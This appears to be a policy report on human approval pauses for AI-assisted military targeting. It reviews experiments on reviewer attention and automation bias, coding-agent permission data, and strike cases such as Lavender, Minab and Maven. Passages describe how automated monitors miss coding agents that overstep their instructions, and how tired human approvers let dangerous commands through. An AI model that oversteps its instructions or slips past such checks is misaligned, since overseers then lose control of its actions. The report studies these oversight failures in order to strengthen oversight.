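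The minimum pause would apply by default to attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles. It would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets, shells and missiles. Some of these systems have only milliseconds to react. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, with notice to Congress. They could also require longer pauses, for example where many civilians are nearby.

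A five-second wait would be an authorization break only if the law also required the weapon to keep waiting until someone approved. The group seems to intend this, since in its full paper it calls for human approval to be the default and full autonomy an exception that commanders must justify.

The group takes its figures mainly from two experiments, neither of which concerned planning. Lu, Coster and de Winter wanted to know how quickly someone in a self-driving car could take over (*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, 2017). They showed 34 people animated clips of highway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked which were faster or slower than their own.

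Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had 24 people play a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a computer simulation. Participants had to shoot enemies and spare friends, and could call up a map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. In some rounds, the dots lagged ten seconds behind the soldiers' real positions.

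| Mark | How the proposal uses it | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | With less time, people can't build even minimal awareness | The shortest viewing time in a seven-person pilot, where people pressed a key once they would feel safe taking over the car |
| 5 seconds | The proposed minimum | Nothing directly. No clip lasted five seconds, and the figure is the midpoint between 3 and 7 |
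| 7 seconds | After this, more time brings diminishing returns | People's count of the cars stopped improving clearly at about 7 seconds, but their placement of the cars improved up to about 12 and their judgment of speeds up to 20 |
| 10 seconds | After this, waiting has real costs | The age of the data on the blue dots. Nobody had to wait ten seconds before shooting |

The driving experiment by Lu and colleagues supports the general idea that people need several seconds to take in a scene. But they describe three levels of awareness, and acknowledge that they mostly tested the first: perceiving what is there, as opposed to understanding what it means or projecting what will happen next. Judging speeds, which helps with projection, took participants the longest.

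Other driving studies suggest different minimums. Lu and colleagues cite a simulator study in which few drivers with 2 seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. They also cite *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, which compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to notice a potential pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

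The ten-second mark rests on a misreading of Bryant and Smith, whose finding is about the danger of old data, not how long someone should think. When the data lagged, participants shot many more friends and hit about as many enemies as before. This matters for an authorization break only if the officer's data stop updating during the break.

Participants in the checkpoint experiment shot about as many friends when the researchers told them about the lag as when they didn't. The round with the warning always came after the round without it, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. In the fictional headquarters, the colonel's screen shows the age of the drone film, but this result suggests that she may not allow for it properly. Software that blocks an order based on old film doesn't rely on her to do so.

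Neither experiment applies well to planning. Drivers and soldiers at a checkpoint have the relevant scene in front of them, but the colonel has to judge a written order and may need to notice that a record is out of date or that an option is missing. Five seconds isn't long enough to read the order. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each order could approve 720 an hour, nine times the 80 that the officer using Maven Smart System could sign off on.

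The minimum would therefore rule out only reviews that are far too short, such as the 3.6 seconds per proposal one person would have when deciding 1,000 an hour. Americans for Responsible Innovation presents it as a starting point. The group calls time "necessary but insufficient" and also asks for training, better displays and a command culture that encourages doubt. In the group's example, the officer could wait five seconds and still not know whether the radio signal came from the boat in the picture.

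### Ten seconds with the advice on screen

A longer pause did better in an experiment. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people answered 30 two-option science questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the advice of a simulated AI assistant that was often wrong, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant.

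When someone's trust was high, the software paused for ten seconds after showing the advice, and people then switched less often from their own answer to a wrong one. When trust was low, the researchers tried a pause before the advice to make people more willing to accept good advice, but it didn't help. Each condition had only 30 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A headquarters would have trouble copying this design because the software timed its pauses using trust ratings that participants gave after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from people's behavior, but none of their methods was accurate enough. A headquarters could instead pause before every severe action, but 30 questions are too few to show whether the pause would still work after weeks of use.

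People don't necessarily use extra time to question the AI's advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) compared people making decisions with AI advice under higher and lower stakes. Those with more at stake took longer, yet they tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. This was a trend rather than a firm result, but it is a reason not to assume that officers will be more skeptical simply because lives are at risk. They may instead become more comfortable with a recommendation as they spend longer looking at it.

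### Answering before seeing the advice

Research on automation bias suggests that some people need more help than others to resist a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency leveled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests that a one-day course on AI may not be enough training for a headquarters' reviewers.

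Kahn has since argued that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example of when a person should stay out of the way. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. A break that encourages people to overrule good proposals can also do harm. A break should help reviewers reject bad proposals, which is harder than getting them to reject more proposals.

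Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can rely on a machine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One made participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when the suggestions came with only an explanation, though they still followed many. They also tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

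The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, however, describes a later experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs all failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Forced questions may therefore be least effective for reviewers who are not inclined to think hard about a decision, even though those reviewers have the greatest need for them.

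Committing to an answer first doesn't fully protect people from AI errors, even when they know the subject. Srinivasan and Thomason repeated part of their research with doctors, who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. Their own answers are still useful because they can be compared with the AI's. If the colonel writes "construction crane" and the agents label it "launcher", the release program can detect the disagreement and request another source. If she had seen the agents' label first, she might have written "launcher" too, and the program would have had no disagreement to detect.

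### Questioning a plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision closer to reviewing a plan than choosing an ingredient is. The study gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI system produced a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or unnecessary steps. The participants rated whether the work was ready, answered a question about the plan, and then rated the work again.

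One group had to name an assumption behind at least one step. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises. A fourth only clicked a button marked "Proceed", which is roughly how many approval screens work.

Naming an assumption did the most to stop people from accepting faulty work, and it added no measurable mental burden. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Yet people found the question about a step failing more helpful. This preference and the complaints about the best designs in the 2021 experiment are good reason not to choose an approval screen by asking officers which one they like.

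For the strike order, the software could ask the colonel to name an assumption the plan depends on. She might write that nobody lives in the warehouse district, realize that she doesn't know, and call someone who does. In the experiment, people could choose from a list of assumptions or write their own. It would be safer to have the colonel write her own, because an agent that has overlooked the residents would probably leave them off its list too.

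The participants reviewed documents with little at stake, and the researchers had fixed the plans beforehand. A question that is interesting in the first five tasks could also become a formality by the five-hundredth. An officer could then meet the requirement by typing "target is valid" every time without thinking about it.

### Information that can change the answer

If the colonel has no way to tell a crane from a launcher, thinking harder won't help. Having the AI explain its recommendation may not help either. Studies reviewed in *AI Watchdog* found that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

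So an explanation should make the answer easy to check. A paragraph on why the object resembles a launcher only gives the colonel more reasons to agree. A still from the film beside photographs of a launcher and a crane would let her compare them in seconds.

Explaining why the machine might be wrong also seems to help. Srinivasan and Thomason had the assistant give reasons against its own recommendation when users' trust was high, and reasons in favor when it was low. The largest effects across their experiments were a 38 percent cut in inappropriate reliance and a 20 percent gain in accuracy. The agent could show the colonel the strongest case that the object is a crane, but it may not make that case well if it hasn't detected its error.

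Information from an independent source avoids that weakness. In another experiment, Bryant and Smith compared participants at the checkpoint who relied on sight alone with participants who had an aid for identifying friendly soldiers. Some used the map with blue dots, this time without lag. Others had a device on the rifle that sent a signal to the target and lit up if a friendly soldier's equipment replied. Participants with either aid shot more enemies and fewer friendly soldiers than those without one.

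The rifle device helped because it detected something that the soldier's eyes couldn't. A patrol's report does the same for the colonel. But the simulated device was always right, unlike a real one. Its light also stayed off for anyone who wasn't a friend, so a soldier who treated "not a friend" as "enemy" could shoot a civilian. A second source used to check a strike has to be able to show that the target is civilian, not only whether it is friendly.

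### The surgical checklist

The best measurements of enforced pauses come from surgery, because hospitals record which patients die. Under the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, the team stops before anesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each stop, they confirm facts aloud, such as who the patient is, where the surgeon will cut, and whether the patient has had antibiotics. The pause therefore combines time with specific questions and information from several people.

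Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They compared about 3,700 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with about 4,000 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate fell from 11 percent to 7 percent.

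Ontario then adopted surgical checklists across the province and began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after adoption. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71 percent to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate went from 3.86 percent to 3.82 percent.

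Checklists may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The data are therefore compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth, which would save many lives across a province, but not with anything close to the halving at the eight hospitals.

Part of the difference may be because Ontario's patients were already less than half as likely to die as those in the earlier study, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and the staff knew researchers were watching, which could have made them more careful in other ways.

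How people used the checklist probably mattered too. At the eight hospitals, local teams introduced it, and the share of patients who received all six basic safety steps tracked by researchers rose from 34 percent to 57 percent, so staff behavior changed when the pause was introduced. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but those reports show only that someone filled in the checklist. In an editorial on the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams probably hadn't really used it, and that introducing a checklist properly takes longer than three months.

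A military headquarters is likely to resemble Ontario's hospitals more than the eight hospitals. An order could make every unit pause before a strike, and the release program's log could prove that every unit did. But the log would look the same whether officers reviewed the strike carefully or treated the pause as paperwork. A better record would include details of what they checked, such as the name of the patrol leader who confirmed the target and the time of the call.

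### Permission requests from software agents

Coding agents provide the largest body of evidence on how people respond to repeated approval requests from a machine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of requests to run a command or take a similar step. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent. These high rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe, and even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe.

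To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text had changed, so approving it did nothing. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

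Turan's simulation assumed that reviewers tire in this way, and these results are evidence that real people do, although the testers started far below the perfect record of his fresh reviewer. Their detection rate would have been slightly above the earlier example's break-even rate of about 15 percent at the start of a session and well below it by the end.

Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's commands and blocks the ones it considers dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89 percent) and missed 116. The testers rejected only six of those 116 (5 percent), so using both would have raised the total to 943. A second reviewer who clicks through requests adds almost nothing, even after a check that makes quite different kinds of mistakes.

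Anthropic ran this study to support a change in its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared in a session, so the people who saw it late may have differed in other ways. But the conclusion would hold even after a fairly large correction, because people would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands if the detection rate tripled.

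Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier post, the company acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully. The automated check missed 17 percent of the 52 real cases tested in that post, all of which involved an agent overstepping its instructions. An automated check could come before the colonel's review of a strike order, but with a miss rate like that, which is much too high, it could not replace the review.

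Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of whole plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, so the difference doesn't directly measure how carefully they review each. But it does show that the same people, using the same product, will push back when a request is worth reading. Plans also come up less often than commands, which makes it easier for users to push back.

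As users gain experience with Claude Code, they become more likely to stop approving each step. Blockchain.News reports that, in an Anthropic study of how people use the agent, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they do so especially during complex tasks or when something looks unusual.

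These users have replaced authorization breaks with monitoring and an emergency stop. This is reasonable for much coding work, because they can restore an earlier version of a file, but it would be a poor model for strikes.

### How approving can wear down the approver

The figures so far concern a single session or a user's growing habits. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that over months and years, "oversight degrades the overseer." They think reliable oversight needs attention, expert knowledge and a clear picture of what the agent is doing, and that extended use of AI erodes all three.

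The argument starts with the user, who is trying to finish a task while also checking that the agent acts safely. Agents produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, so people look for shortcuts. For example, some experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

The shortcuts then reduce people's practice at the underlying work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the better a machine gets, the less its operators practice, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues see early signs of the same problem with AI agents. They add that poor oversight could reinforce itself, because developers train models on human feedback. If people carelessly approve a bad action, a future model may learn that it was good.

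An officer who has built hundreds of target files by hand knows where the mistakes tend to be. If AI agents build all the files, her successors may only ever have reviewed finished ones. They could follow every step of the approval process and still not know which details should worry them.

People don't need a skill that machines now perform better when someone else can check the result, just as few people need to do long division by hand. This reasoning is weaker for a final approval, because its whole purpose is to catch the machine's mistakes.

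Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at well-chosen points and to help users recover their understanding of the task before they decide. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognize fatigue, and keep them practicing the work itself. The paper draws on other people's research and doesn't test these remedies. The case for rotation is fairly strong given how quickly the testers' detection rate fell. The case for regular practice rests more on experience with older kinds of automation, and confirming its value with agents would take years.

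### What to add besides time

When a reviewer uses the break to judge a single identification, the best-supported change is to have her record her own answer before she sees the agents' answer. The colonel would watch the drone film without the label, record what she sees, and only then be shown the label. For a whole plan, she would name one assumption it depends on. Experiments support both methods, but the failure with psychiatric risk shows that neither is dependable, and a headquarters shouldn't ask several such questions in the hope of a larger effect.

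The checkpoint evidence for giving reviewers current information from an independent source is small and simulated, but it is easy to see why such information works, and it helps even a reviewer who isn't inclined to think hard. If the headquarters could make only one improvement for strikes, a patrol's report would probably be worth more than any change to the approval screen.

Reviewers scrutinize a few complete plans more closely than a stream of small commands, and they need relief before their attention fails. Grouping commands into plans and relieving reviewers also reduce the number of approvals, so neither conflicts with the load ceiling. Surgical practice suggests that officers should state aloud what they have confirmed, to someone who can contradict them, and Ontario's experience shows that a mandate may achieve little without this.

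Only one small experiment supports a fixed delay, which makes it the least supported of these features. It is still worth having because it guards against accidental clicks and gives the other features time to work. None of the experiments tested officers approving real operations, so the headquarters should treat each feature as a promising design, not as proof that its approvals are sound. The length of the pause should depend on what the colonel has to do during it. If she has to watch the film, name an assumption and hear from a patrol, the button can stay disabled until she has done all three.

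## What human approval has meant in war

Wars provide real cases of people approving strikes, but these cases are poorly documented because armed forces usually keep secret what the software displayed, how long the officer looked at it and what else anyone knew at the time. The best-documented case is more than twenty years old.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force inquiry.

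The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system detected the Tornado, which had just begun its descent. Their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are meant to answer, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules for self-defense allowed.

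FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which in the inquiry's summary means that it was working without its normal links to headquarters. The software classified the aircraft, but people still launched the missile.

The battery's crew had almost nothing to check the software against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with another battery nearby and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. Coalition aircraft also answered to simpler, unencrypted identification codes, but nobody had loaded them into the crew's system. The Tornado's encrypted identification had failed, most likely because of a power fault that didn't show in the cockpit. The battery therefore received no identification reply, which the system counted as a sign of a hostile missile.

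The software's threat criteria were also too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been based on what Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", with little practice at spotting false alarms. The Register (2004) quotes a description of the troops as inexperienced, but the inquiry's summary describes them as fully trained. If the summary is right, more of the same training wouldn't have helped.

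The British summary of the Tornado case mentions none of the contrary human observations that Talbert describes, and this crew's problem was that nothing contradicted what the screen showed.

More time would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew didn't know that, and if a missile really had been coming, waiting could have killed them. Loading the missing codes would have been a much safer remedy than asking every crew to hold fire whenever a missile appeared to be coming.

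The second shootdown killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk in April 2003. The automatic mode mattered much more in this case. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers moved from standby to ready. The system was set to fire automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to fire.

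According to that account, the officer thought there was still a decision to make, but the order to get ready was the last human step. The standby setting worked as an authorization break because the launchers couldn't fire until a person changed it, although that person didn't know what he was authorizing. The fictional colonel would face the same danger if opening a strike order for review also released it.

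### Lavender in Gaza

By some accounts, Israeli reviewers in the Gaza war spent 20 seconds on each person, who posed no immediate threat to them, while the Patriot crew had a minute to deal with what looked like a missile about to hit them. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an Israeli system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

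The officers said that for low-ranking suspects, the reviewer mainly had to confirm that the person was a man. The reviewer did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked the name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

The officers also said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 percent were correct, and then authorized wide use of the list. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. The strikes often hit family homes, so a strike based on one wrong name could kill many people who were not on any list.

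A check of the target's sex can catch a mistake only when the software has marked a woman. If it has mistaken a man for a militant with the same name, the reviewer will confirm that he is male and approve the strike. Similarly, commanders could use the sample to estimate how often the list was wrong, but not to identify the wrong names.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. The military was describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they say happened under pressure, so both accounts could be partly true. They can't both be right about whether the software marked people as suspects.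 Abraham's sources are anonymous, and the military has not opened the system's records to outsiders. In a later article on military AI, Just Security still writes of Israel's "reported use" of Lavender, and adds that operators often treated its recommendations as if a person had made the decision.

If the officers' account is accurate, a shortage of reviewers doesn't obviously explain why each review took only 20 seconds. Reviewing 37,000 names at that speed takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, which 50 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in a month. Analysts who can judge such intelligence are scarce in a war, and the army may have wanted the targets sooner. But the war lasted much longer than a month, and commanders, not the software, chose to accept one error in ten.

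### The school in Minab

The American strike on a primary school in Minab on February 28, 2026 was the deadliest reported strike of the war with Iran, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). Death counts range from about 150 to 175, and most of the victims were children. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so this account relies on press reports that cite unnamed officials.

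The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. American forces were attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

It is less clear what the officers believed the building was. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but could not say whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for the depot.

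The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that the school had been walled off from the base by 2016 and that new satellite images showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. A recent image might have been enough to identify the building as a school.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a July CNN report that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had built-in alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again. According to Harici, a Turkish outlet, the software also required a senior officer's approval before anyone could add a target to a strike list. In the CNN text carried by KEYT, two sources said that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets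 at the start of the war.

If these accounts are right, an authorization break held the target until a senior officer approved it. The commanders also had the most important information, that the record might be wrong. But the alert was only advice, so the officer could approve the target anyway and, with a war about to start, did. A block on overdue records would have required someone to re-examine the building, or at least to log an override under their name.

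AI's role is still in dispute. Common Dreams reported that a group of House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March whether the military had used Maven Smart System to identify the school and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. A week later, Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarized a Semafor article in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed people.

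In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review attributed the strike on an Iranian school to flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays that account, but its headline mentions only AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

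These versions conflict less than their headlines do. Relying too much on software is a human error, and software that works as designed will still pass on an outdated record. None of the public accounts establishes that an AI system chose the school or displayed it to the officer who approved the strike. They agree much more closely about the outdated data, which could have caused the same strike in a headquarters without AI.

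The Pentagon opened a further investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that the results were still unpublished. The same month, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described a new demand from Congress for the findings. They were still unreleased on November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

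### What witnesses told Congress

In testimony quoted by KTVZ, Hegseth had told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. That may well be true of Minab, where the reports describe senior officers approving the target, but it offers little reassurance because the school was on the target list after their approval.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, took up this gap between approving a strike and controlling it at a hearing on September 16, 2026, held to examine what military AI means for human rights. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance, which Anna Mysyshyn directs.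 Oliverio reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Mysyshyn made her remark that an approval button doesn't demonstrate control at this hearing.

The two human rights groups had broader complaints. Human Rights Watch warned in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, that armed forces are bringing AI into judgments about whom to attack and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. Amnesty International USA has accused the administration of shrinking and defunding the offices that work to reduce civilian harm. Those offices matter directly to approvals because their staff might tell a commander that a building is now a school. Bloomberg's sources also listed staffing cuts among the causes at Minab.

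Nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the witness list, so the testimony is an argument by informed outsiders and can't show what any particular officer saw.

### Maven in Syria and Somalia

For most strikes, the public doesn't know whether AI was involved. One exception is an attack in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for the civilian harm monitor Airwars, describes the attack, drawing on Manson's book.

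Most American surveillance was aimed at Baghdadi's compound. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Three men were inside. According to Barakat, the survivor, they were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that he was a civilian victim and never released the results of a second review.

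The software correctly detected a vehicle but could not determine who was in it or why they were there. The commander had to judge that during a raid. CSIS says that Maven's users check the labels its vision models produce, and that this lets the military decide faster without losing rigor. In Barisha, even a perfect check of the label would only have confirmed that there was a vehicle. It is not public how long the commander had to decide or what else he could see.

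Shabibi then looks for a wider pattern in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, also published by The Intercept, compares Airwars records from the two years before Maven arrived with those from the two years after. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the results, and the deaths per strike in this table are calculated from its figures.

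| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19. Maven could have contributed to both increases, since software that finds targets faster may lead to more attacks, but a decision in Washington to attack more often could have too.

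The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed an Obama-era rule that required near certainty before a strike. This came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of either Maven or the rule change.

The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from 14 percent to a little over 20 percent, could also easily be chance, because 14 percent of 64 strikes is only about nine.

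Comparing different years reverses the trend. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reported an earlier Airwars count that covers whole presidencies. Under Bush and Obama, 67 strikes and ground operations killed at least 59 civilians, or 0.88 deaths per operation. In Trump's first term, 276 killed at least 134, or 0.49 per operation. This drop doesn't show that Maven made strikes safer, for the same reasons that the newer figures don't show it made them more dangerous.

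The article acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of strikes. The public data support its more modest conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but they can't show that Maven increased harm either.

A proper test would compare strikes made with Maven's help to strikes made without it, in the same months and under the same rules. That requires a record of whether the software found each target and what the person who approved the strike checked. The Pentagon may not have one. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, published by Tech Policy Press, says that when the Pentagon was pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. With a log like the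 release program's, the Pentagon could check this in seconds.

### Which failures a longer pause could have fixed

The individual cases can be sorted by cause, though the entries for Lavender and Minab depend on anonymous sources. Nobody outside the military knows how the strikes in Somalia were approved, so those figures can't be sorted this way.

| Case | Main failures | Would a longer pause alone have helped? |
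|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No time, no independent information, and a threat definition that was too broad | Probably, but at great risk if the missile had been real |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The officer didn't know that his order would lead to a launch | No. There was no separate decision to fire that could be delayed |
| Barisha, 2019 | Perhaps no time, and no information about who was in the vehicle | Unknown |
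| Lavender, 2023–24 | Approval treated as routine, with an accepted error rate | Only if reviewers had used it to examine the intelligence |
| Minab, 2026 | Bad data upstream, and warnings that commanders overrode | Only if someone had used it to check the building again |

The Tornado is the one case where waiting would probably have been enough. The aircraft was about to change course, and the crew would then have seen the symbol change without doing anything. Watching the van or car in Barisha drive on might have provided similar evidence, but nobody has published enough to say.

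Waiting doesn't correct a target record. If the officer who approved the Minab target had waited an hour, the entry on the screen would still have described the wrong building. An analyst who spent that hour checking a new satellite picture might have saved the school. Waiting would also have carried little risk, since a building can't drive away and, in the accounts so far, nobody thought this one was about to launch anything. The commanders were in a hurry because of the war's opening schedule.

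Of these failures, routine approval is the hardest to fix by adding time. The experiments on pauses give little reason to expect that a Lavender reviewer would have questioned the list if he had been given five minutes per name instead of 20 seconds but still had to confirm only the target's sex. To question it effectively, he would have needed access to the intelligence, an instruction to look for reasons a name might be wrong, and commanders who would accept a shorter list. If he had rejected one name in ten, the army would have had to decide whether to treat those rejections as a success or a delay.

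## What a pause costs in speed

The commanders who bypassed the warnings about Minab were reportedly in a hurry because the war was about to start. Their haste seems to have gained them nothing, but a force that waits can lose a target, a ship or its own soldiers. How much it loses depends on what else has to happen during the wait and what the opponent does meanwhile.

### The decision cycle

Operational tempo is the rate at which a force decides and acts, especially relative to its opponent. Officers often explain its value with a cycle described by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel: observe, orient, decide, act. A force gathers information, works out what it means, chooses an action and carries it out. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again.

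If one side completes the cycle in 10 minutes and the other in 30, the faster side can change the situation three times by the time the slower side acts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the full paper behind the proposal for a five-second minimum pause, accepts that the faster side has a structural advantage.

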